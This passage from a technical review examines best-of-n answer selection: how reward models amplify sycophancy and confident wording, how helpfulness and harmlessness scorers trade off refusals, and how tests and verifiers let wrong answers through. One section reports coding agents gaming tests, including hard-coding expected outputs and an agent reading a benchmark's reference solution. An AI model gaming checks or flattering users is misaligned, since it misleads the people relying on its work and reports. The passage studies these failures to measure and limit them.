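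The ordinary preference model again reduced sycophancy, but somewhat less than the truth-prompted version and much less than the ideal scorer. On the hardest level, about 75% of its selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal scorer. The ideal scorer failed only on misconceptions for which none of the 4,096 candidates was truthful. A truthful candidate existed for the other 75% of misconceptions, but the preference model picked one for only about a third of them.

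These percentages are rough because the hardest level has only 33 misconceptions, and a few of them are debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. The model also had instructions to deceive, so the experiment shows how well a scorer can find the truth among mostly dishonest answers, not what best-of-n does to an ordinary model.

Direct comparisons show why the scorer missed so many truthful answers. It rated a sycophantic answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above a sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers had an advantage because another preference model had picked each one as the best of 4,096, while the explained corrections weren't selected this way. Crowd workers who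 weren't allowed to look anything up also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The experiments therefore support the claim that the scorer left much more sycophancy than a better scorer would have, but they don't show that selecting with it was worse than not selecting at all.

Mimicry sycophancy fell under best-of-n but rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model. Feedback sycophancy also rose during that training. The starting models and prompts differed too, so reinforcement learning may not be the reason mimicry rose instead of falling.

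### How raters' preferences reach the selected answers

Shapira and colleagues, whose formula for best-of-n appeared earlier, also explain where a scorer's preference for agreement comes from. They consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and compare each answer that agrees with each answer that corrects the user. If P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in such a pair, the raters' bias is:

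B = average of ln( P / (1 − P) )

In the usual formula for reward models, ln(P / (1 − P)) is the difference between the two answers' scores. A reward model that reproduces the raters' choices perfectly therefore scores agreeing answers higher by B on average.

The next step is optimization. In the ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the share of agreeing answers changes by:

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

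Here g is 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for others, r is the score, β is the degree of caution, and both terms are computed over the original model's answers. If β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and whether sycophancy rises or falls depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average score. It rises if B is positive and falls if B is negative.

B can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose a model corrects the user half the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely agreeing answers. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth to the correction only 1% of the time because it is so bad. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so B is about −0.09, and slight reinforcement learning would make the model agree less often.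 But best-of-2 picks the higher-scoring of two answers, however large the gap. When one answer agrees and the other corrects, the agreeing answer wins nine times out of ten, so best-of-2 would raise the share of agreement from 50% to 70%. The same reward model can thus reduce sycophancy under slight reinforcement learning and increase it under best-of-2, even with the same starting model.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions with a user's mistaken belief attached. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers when told to agree and 64 when told to correct the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n increases sycophancy on those prompts and reduces it on the others, so a benchmark average can improve even though answers to about a third of the questions become more sycophantic.

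Raters may favor agreement because they find it supportive or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

More recent reward models still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on multiple-choice questions. They kept only the questions for which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing, and then added a suggestion from the user.

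| Reward model | Favored the user's wrong answer | Favored the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

An ideal scorer would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, rejected the right answer in 40% of cases even when the user suggested it, so its errors look more like general inaccuracy than a preference for agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always favored agreeing with the user when the user was right, and usually did so when the user was wrong. Size and general quality don't fully prevent agreement with wrong suggestions, since the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models differ by 27 points on them.

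### Preference data or earlier training

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training with human preferences, and Sharma and colleagues found evidence for this. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 label them for 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness. They then used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

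Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how much of the preference for agreement is harmful. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so they also recorded whether the user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

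When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A scorer trained on Chatbot Arena votes could therefore learn to side with users who are in the wrong in a quarrel. Selection can also amplify a small preference. With ties removed, raters in the Anthropic data chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. If a scorer learned that preference for a trait found in 10% of answers, and the scores followed a bell curve, best-of-64 would return an answer with the trait about 18% of the time.

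Sycophancy may also begin before any preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was about +0.3 points.

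The result may depend on what a benchmark measures. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviors with different origins. Every base model already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and gave it more weight if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models mostly did not give up an answer when the user merely objected, but every version with further training did so more than its base model.

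Yao and colleagues also separate how far a suggestion moves a model from how likely the model was to give its original answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 95% of the time and the user's wrong answer 5% of the time, so the log-odds of the right answer are about 3. A suggestion that lowers them by 1.5 still leaves the right answer at 82%. Greedy decoding would show no sycophancy, but 18% of sampled answers would agree with the user. A set of 16 candidates would then include at least one such answer 96% of the time, and a scorer that favored agreement could select it.

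These findings conflict less for selection than for training. Sycophantic candidates can come from any stage of training, but the scorer determines whether best-of-n returns more or fewer of them than ordinary sampling. Yang and colleagues' evidence that sycophancy starts early is therefore compatible with a preference model making it worse. Their three models were also trained with methods that learn directly from preferred and rejected answers, so the study didn't test selection with a separate reward model.

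### Truthful answers and confident ones

Early evidence that selection can improve truthfulness comes from OpenAI's *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and cite sources. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained it to imitate people who answered questions with a text-based browser. They then trained a reward model on comparisons between answers with references, and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers.

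On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, 75% of the largest WebGPT model's best-of-64 answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. These scores were higher than those of any plain GPT-3 model, but the improvement can't be attributed to selection, because WebGPT also had web access and extra training, and the published comparison doesn't include WebGPT without selection. The 75% figure is also slightly inflated, because cutting the answers to 50 tokens left about 3% of them empty, and empty answers counted as true.

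A second test did isolate the effect of selection. On questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Another reward model, trained on separate data, predicted these preferences well. But the raters considered coherence and usefulness as well as accuracy, so the 68% doesn't measure truthfulness.

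Nakano and colleagues saw that selection could go wrong because raters judged whether the references supported an answer. This rewards a model for citing sources that look convincing even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. One of the selected model's answers included the claim that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Citations can make such an answer seem more authoritative than it would without them.

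Newer tests show directly that reward models favor confident wording. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without this hedge to the same answer with it. When only the right answer was hedged, accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

This could make best-of-n less honest even if its answers are no less accurate. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time but hedges in half of its samples because it is unsure. At n = 4, a scorer that always prefers the direct version would select a hedged answer only one time in 16, so users would see far fewer of the warnings. Fein and colleagues attached one fixed phrase to short answers, so the effect on natural expressions of doubt in longer answers may be smaller.

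Optimization doesn't always bring out this preference. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the same reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B. The Llama model's expressed confidence didn't change. When they subtracted points for length, its answers became shorter as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same.

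Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift from one superficial feature to another. If the reward model favors both length and confidence, a penalty on length leaves confidence as an easier way to score well. Best-of-n could cause the same shift by choosing among short answers instead of long ones, although this experiment tested only reinforcement learning. They recommend that developers who correct a reward model measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness after best-of-n or training, because accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs can't reveal such a shift.

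### Helpfulness, harmlessness and refusals

A scorer that rewards only helpfulness will tend to select compliance with harmful requests, since a refusal doesn't help the user do what they asked. If the scorer always ranks compliance above refusal, a model that complies in only 2% of samples will comply in 73% of best-of-64 answers. A model that refuses reliably on its own may therefore be unsafe when used with such a scorer.

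Scoring only harmlessness has the opposite problem. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (*Red Teaming*) describes a 2022 Anthropic project in which people tried to provoke harmful replies and marked which of two replies was less harmful. Preference models with up to 52 billion parameters learned to predict these choices. For each message, a language model wrote 16 replies, and the software showed the two that the preference model scored as least harmful.

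Those comparisons don't reward a reply for being useful. A perfect harmlessness scorer would give a refusal and a safe, useful answer equal scores, but a real one makes errors. It may give a correct answer about killing a computer process a lower score because the words resemble a violent request, while a short refusal contains almost nothing that could be mistaken for harm. If each of the 16 replies to such a question had a 20% chance of being a refusal, and the scorer always preferred refusals, both of the replies shown would be refusals 86% of the time.

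Combining the two scores can fix both problems, as in this invented example:

| Prompt and reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question, answered | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless question, refused | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Dangerous request, carried out | 3 | −6 | −3 |
| Dangerous request, refused | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Dangerous request, refused with a safe alternative | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

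The helpfulness score alone selects an answer to the harmless question and compliance with the dangerous request. The harmlessness score alone selects a plain refusal of both. Their sum selects an answer to the harmless question and, for the dangerous request, a refusal that offers a safe alternative. If harmlessness counts only half as much, the sum selects compliance with the dangerous request, and if it counts more than ten times as much, the sum selects a refusal of the harmless question.

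Developers can also train one reward model to discourage both harmful replies and needless refusals. The training data described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) ranks a safe reply above a harmful one for each harmful prompt, and a normal answer above a needless refusal for safe prompts. The needless refusals come from a model given templated instructions to refuse, so the reward model may be less reliable on subtler ones, such as a vague answer that leaves out the useful part.

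In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless prompts is the average of two scores. A Skywork model's score encourages helpful answers, and GPT-5-mini's score discourages refusals. GPT-5-mini rates replies on a scale from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a reply that refuses even safe, related requests, with partial or hedged answers at 2.

This reward is for training, where the developer has labeled which prompts are harmless. A program that selects answers for live users has no such labels. If it applies the refusal penalty to every request, it will also favor answers that comply with dangerous ones. It therefore has to decide first whether a request is harmless, and an error in that decision affects the scores of all n candidates.

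Few experiments report how refusal rates change as n grows, so the size of these effects in current systems is uncertain. Measuring them would require counting refusals separately on harmful and harmless prompts at several values of n, because opposite changes could cancel out in a combined average.

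## Selecting answers by tests and verifiers

For code and mathematics, software can often select answers by checking whether they are correct rather than whether people would like them. This software, called a verifier, may be a set of tests, a proof checker or a model trained to recognize correct solutions. Most verifiers accept some wrong answers. How often those are selected as more answers are sampled depends largely on whether the verifier gives a graded score or just a pass or fail.

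### Pass or fail

Suppose a share c of a model's answers to a problem is correct. Correct answers always pass, and each wrong answer passes with probability f. A random answer is then correct and passes with probability c, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − c)f. The share of correct answers among those that pass is:

c / (c + (1 − c)f)

If c is 2% and f is 5%, this is 0.02 / 0.069, or 29%. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, because more sampling adds correct and false passes in the same proportion.

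| n | Some answer passes | Returned answer is correct | Returned answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 51% | 15% | 36% |
| 50 | 97% | 28% | 69% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 29% | 71% |

The chance of a correct result never falls as n grows, but the chance of a false pass rises two and a half times as fast. The software usually reports that it found nothing at n = 1, but at n = 100 it nearly always returns an answer, usually a wrong one.

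Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version in which the verifier also rejects some correct answers. Once an answer passes, further samples can't improve the expected result, so sampling can stop. On a set of programming contest problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget.

Rejecting correct answers matters most when there are few attempts. With one attempt, a coding agent solved 32.5% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, but only 25.1% when a language model also had to approve the fix.

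Language models used as judges can accept a large share of wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the eight judges that Iyengar examined accepted 93% of correct answers but also 51% of wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 53%, because a vote reinforces a mistake that most judges share. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same vote reduced the acceptance of wrong answers and, with 64 samples, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

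Better tests lower f, but hard problems need extremely good ones. If c is 2%, tests would have to catch about 99.8% of wrong programs for 90% of the passing ones to be correct. One way to improve tests is to have a coding agent write them. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) started with 1,964 attempts by language models at 41 recent contest problems, of which 596 passed all the public sample tests. Tests written by a coding agent caught more of the bad programs among those 596 than any of five alternative test sets did.

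### Why hard problems collect the false passes

Tests are less reliable on problems the model rarely solves. If 5% of wrong programs pass, then 97% of passing programs are correct on a problem the model solves 60% of the time, but only 29% are correct on a problem it solves 2% of the time. Easy problems are also usually finished within an attempt or two, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

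Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed the consequences in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. They selected programs with the original tests, then used a much larger set to check whether those programs were correct.

For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they classed 58% of the problems as easy and 42% as hard. On average, the model solved the easy ones 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time, and a wrong program passed 25% of the time. If the software samples until something passes, these averages give the following results:

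| Maximum attempts | Correct program | Wrong program that passes | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

The first attempt produces five correct programs for every false pass, but the third adds more false passes than correct programs. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, a developer should stop after two attempts, even if sampling is free. If the harm is more than about five times the good, the developer shouldn't use this model with these tests.

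Experiments with real samples gave similar results. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues compared.

They also found that many weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer, even with unlimited attempts. This happens whenever the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy exceeds the share of correct programs among those from the weaker model that pass the tests. For example, one program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

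Those models and benchmarks are now old, and the effect came largely from problems whose tests were poor. The arithmetic still applies to any problem that a current model rarely solves.

Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite pattern. On HumanEval, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model, did. The results differ mostly because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues mostly measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the stronger model solves a problem 90% of the time and the weaker one 10% of the time. With Iyengar's rates, 97% of the stronger model's passing programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weaker model's, because the stronger model makes far fewer mistakes, even though each one is more likely to pass the tests. A developer who switches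 to a stronger model should therefore measure f again.

### When the verifier gives a graded score

When a graded score selects the answer, a larger n can lead to a worse one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues observed this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), a year before Gao and colleagues published their curves for reward models. Cobbe's team trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on school mathematics, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and then trained a verifier to predict whether a solution had reached the right final answer.

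Returning the top-scoring of 100 solutions made the small model slightly more accurate than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy kept improving up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches eventually find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The verifier learned from imperfect labels, since some training solutions reached the right number through bad reasoning. It worked well even when it was much smaller than the model writing the solutions, which suggested to the researchers that it often relied on rough cues. Choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-scoring solutions made the result less dependent on any single score. The vote worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

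The same scores can be safe under one selection rule and harmful under another. Suppose 30% of solutions are correct and score 0.9, 69% are wrong and score 0.2, and 1% are wrong but score 0.99. A program that returns a random solution scoring above 0.8 will usually return a correct one. A program that returns the top-scoring solution will return a wrong one whenever the candidates include a solution that scores 0.99.

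| n | Correct when returning any solution above 0.8 | Correct when returning the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 82% | 79% |
| 10 | 94% | 88% |
| 100 | 97% | 37% |
| 400 | 97% | 2% |

Misleading solutions remain a small minority of those that pass under the threshold rule, but a single one is enough for the top-score rule to select a misleading solution.

The top-score rule works better than accepting or rejecting answers when the highest scores are the most reliable. In Iyengar's comparison, it reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500 using a score that combined many verifiers, while accepting or rejecting answers with judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, it reached about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call per answer. Developers therefore have to test both rules on their own task.

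The problem also occurs in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as n grew, selection increasingly favored actions whose predicted scores were too high.

### Programs that game the tests

The false passes discussed so far were honest mistakes that the tests missed. A model can also game the visible tests, for example by hard-coding their expected outputs. For such programs f is close to 100%, so they can make up most of the passes on a hard problem even if the model seldom writes them.

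If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, games the visible tests 1% of the time, and otherwise fails them, 91% of the programs that pass are gamed. A user who takes a single sample gets a gamed program 1% of the time, but one who draws 100 samples and picks one that passes gets a gamed program 61% of the time. If the model solved the problem 60% of the time instead, fewer than 2% of the passing programs would be gamed.

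The most useful measurement is the share of gamed programs among those that pass the visible tests. For a single problem, this share is also the chance that selection returns a gamed program if any program passes. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how training leads to reward hacking, uses this measure because a program that fails the visible tests hasn't exploited them. The study counts a program as gamed only when there is evidence of an exploit, since an honest program can also pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones.

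*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking under selection at decode time. Two open-weight models each attempted 89 tasks in a computer terminal four times. At every turn, the model proposed four or eight actions, and a second language model chose one. With the best setting, Qwen3.6-35B succeeded in 207 of 356 attempts, up from 169 without selection.

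A judge model then examined all 2,300 successful attempts and labeled 17 as reward hacking. The rate was 0.9% without selection and 0.7% with it. These counts are too small to rule out a moderate increase, but they make it unlikely that hacking explains the improvement.

However, the second model chose actions by how much progress they seemed to make, and it never saw the results of the final tests. The experiment therefore doesn't measure what happens when a system uses visible tests to choose among many finished programs. It did produce one clear case of harmful selection, in which the second model repeatedly chose actions on an ambiguous task that led the agent to download the benchmark's files and read the reference solution.

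Other studies measure how often models game tests without any selection. This rate determines the share of gamed solutions among those a selector has to choose from. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents hard contest problems along with most of the test cases. On 145 clear problems, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code in 2.1% and Gemini CLI never. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22%, respectively.

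Selection would probably make matters worse on the ambiguous problems, because few honest programs can pass. On the clear problems, about 70 of Claude Code's programs passed the visible tests. Of these, one was a reward hack and six used shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general. About half of those shortcuts also passed the hidden tests, so holding back some tests of the same kind doesn't catch every shortcut.

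*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests to contradict the written task, so that any passing program had to violate the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-repository tasks with one altered expected result, but only 2.9% of the contest problems altered in the same way. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

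They also let models submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed. Averaged over the models, cheating on one set of contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%. This resembles selection because a model can keep trying until a submission passes, but the model also sees each failure and can change its approach. Best-of-n draws its samples independently, so the increase doesn't show how much cheating best-of-n would add.

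More recent models still look for shortcuts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems, which are also where selection needs the most samples. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a less obvious failure. Coding agents that could run the tests put the tested behavior into a throwaway demo, while the library the user had asked for was unused or missing.

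Training is a separate cause of test-gaming. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable tests, then measured test-gaming on new tasks, including the contradictory ones from ImpossibleBench. Earlier training meant to give the model good character did not stop it from gaming the tests.

### Checkers with no false passes

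If no wrong answer can pass (f = 0), every answer that passes is correct, and drawing more samples only raises the chance of finding one. A model that proves a theorem once in 1,000 tries has a 99% chance of finding a proof in 5,000 samples. If one in 1,000 of its wrong proofs also passed, half of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues give formal proof checkers as the main example. These programs accept a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. A checker may reject a correct proof, for instance because it runs out of time, but that only means drawing more samples. Some ordinary problems have equally reliable checks, such as multiplying two proposed factors to confirm that they give the original number.

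A proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the given formal statement. This is enough if a mathematician wrote the statement carefully. If the model also translates the problem from ordinary language, selecting answers that pass the checker can favor bad translations that are easy to prove.

Suppose a model translates a hard theorem into a formal statement correctly 95% of the time and can prove the correct statement once in 1,000 tries. It proves half of the incorrect statements. More than 96% of the accepted proofs would then be valid proofs of the wrong theorem, however many samples the software drew. Someone therefore has to check the formal statement before the software starts searching for a proof.

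## Ways to limit overoptimization at decode time

Most scorers are less reliable than a proof checker, so a developer who selects outputs with such a scorer has to limit how strongly selection depends on it. The simplest way is to choose n carefully. This requires prompts with true labels, such as human ratings or known answers, that were not used to train the scorer.

### Choosing n on labeled prompts

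Drawing new answers to test each value of n would be wasteful. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, instead estimate the whole curve from one pool, using a formula from the WebGPT work. They draw N answers to a prompt and sort them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If the software picked n of these at random, the answer in position i would win whenever it was picked and the other n − 1 came from the i − 1 answers below it. The average true reward under best-of-n is therefore:

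f(n) = Σᵢ [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] · Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the true reward of the answer in position i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a pool has five answers with true rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, in order of proxy score.

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 |

The top-scoring answer is bad, so the best choice is n = 2. Averaging such curves over many prompts gives the n to use.

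Labeling a large pool is expensive, but most of the labels matter little when n is large. With a pool of 12,500 and n = 100, 99.4% of the selected answers come from the top 5% of the pool. The estimate also doesn't have to be exact if the curve is as flat near its peak as the ones Gao and colleagues fitted. A single n is still a compromise, because half the prompts might do best at n = 4 and the other half at n = 400.

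### Softer selection

Best-of-n always returns the top-scoring answer. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues tested as a remedy, also draws n answers but returns answer i with probability:

exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ)

This applies the same softmax to whole answers, with 1/λ as the temperature. At λ = 0 the method picks an answer at random, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling. As λ grows, it approaches best-of-n. Suppose three answers score 0, 1 and 3, but their true qualities are 0, 1 and 0.5.

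| λ | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 3 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 23% | 63% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 4% | 11% | 84% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 98% | 0.51 |
| Best-of-3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

The gain is small because softening never makes a lower-scoring answer more likely than a higher-scoring one. The best of the three answers comes up at most a third of the time.

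Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They treated a reward model's scores as the truth and made a proxy that matched them except at the top, where better summaries got lower proxy scores. Even when only the top 5% of summaries were affected, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. By then, ordinary best-of-n picks a summary from the affected 5% more than 90% of the time.

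Their own method, Best-of-Poisson, varies n at random. For each request, the software draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the total. Averaging the winner's density n · u^(n−1) over these values of n gives:

density of the winner at u = (μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1))

This is very close to the ideal distribution, which weights each answer by the exponential of its quantile and reaches a given average quantile with the least KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that the gap is at most about 0.007 nats.

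However, best-of-n is nearly ideal too. To reach an average quantile of 80%, the ideal distribution needs 0.617 nats, Best-of-Poisson 0.618 and best-of-4 0.636. Best-of-Poisson also draws 4.7 answers on average instead of 4. Its main advantage is that a developer can adjust μ smoothly, whereas n must be a whole number. If μ is too large, Best-of-Poisson overoptimizes, as best-of-n does when n is too large.

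HedgeTune, from the same paper, sets n, λ or μ from labeled data:

1. It takes the proxy and true scores of a set of answers and converts the proxy scores to quantiles.
2. It estimates how the average true reward would change if the parameter rose slightly. For best-of-n, this slope is ∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du, where r(u) is the true reward at quantile u.
3. It searches for the value at which the slope is zero, and rounds the result if the parameter is n.

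In the paper's toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that the best possible answer has a reward of 1. The average reward rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to a maximum of 0.68 at n = 12 and n = 13, then falls to 0.27 at n = 100.

HedgeTune relies on the theorem that the curve turns at most once, which is false in general. With the cubic counterexample, its search could return the low point near n = 10. For best-of-n, computing the whole curve with the formula that Coste and colleagues used is safer and needs the same labels. For soft best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues warn that the theorem gives no guarantee and that the calculation can be numerically unstable.

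They also ran all three selection methods with the small proxies they had trained, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward peaked and then fell, tuning λ avoided the fall. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The methods so far use the same score for every answer and change only how strongly it counts. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar, since a reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. Their method, called caution, works as follows:

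1. The language model writes ordinary answers to a set of training prompts. These need no labels.
2. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations at one layer for these answers.
3. At selection time, the software measures the predictor's squared error on each candidate. The error tends to be small for familiar kinds of answer and large for unusual ones.
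4. The software subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result.

The method reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages a program to explore by giving it a bonus for reaching states it predicts badly. The method adds about as much computation as scoring the answers takes.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, for n from 1 to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

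| Accuracy: peak → n = 512 | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the fall in accuracy and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues' table shows accuracy dropping 1.5 points from its peak, although they describe it as rising steadily with n.

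On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. A developer could have learned this only by checking answers, because nobody can tell from the scores that the reward model has become harmful. The strength of the penalty matters less. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied its weight from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). Accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2% with a weight of 0, 76.0% with 0.4, and between 79.8% and 81.0% from 0.6 upward.

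The larger predictors reproduced the activations with about half the error of the small ones, but gave slightly lower accuracy at n = 512 (78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the small ones). Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor also has low error on unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer identifies them. Predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations gave at most 74.9% accuracy.

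In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about pounds of laundry first out of 1,000, and the caution penalty moved it to 996th. The answer contained a reasoning mistake, but it also ignored the required format for the final number. Caution may therefore work partly because it favors answers in the usual format, which would help less on open-ended questions.

The penalty also doesn't detect flaws that are common in ordinary answers. If a model flatters users in half of its samples, the predictor reproduces flattery well, so the penalty is small. On creative tasks, the penalty could remove the best answers because they are unusual.

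### Combining several reward models

Another way to find doubtful scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- **Mean:** the average of the five scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the five.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus a multiple of the variance between the five.

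Suppose the five models score answer A at 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, and answer B at 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4. B has the higher mean, 1.2 to 1.0, because of one extreme score. A has the higher worst-case score, 0.9 to 0.5. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts A ahead, at about 1.0 to 0.2.

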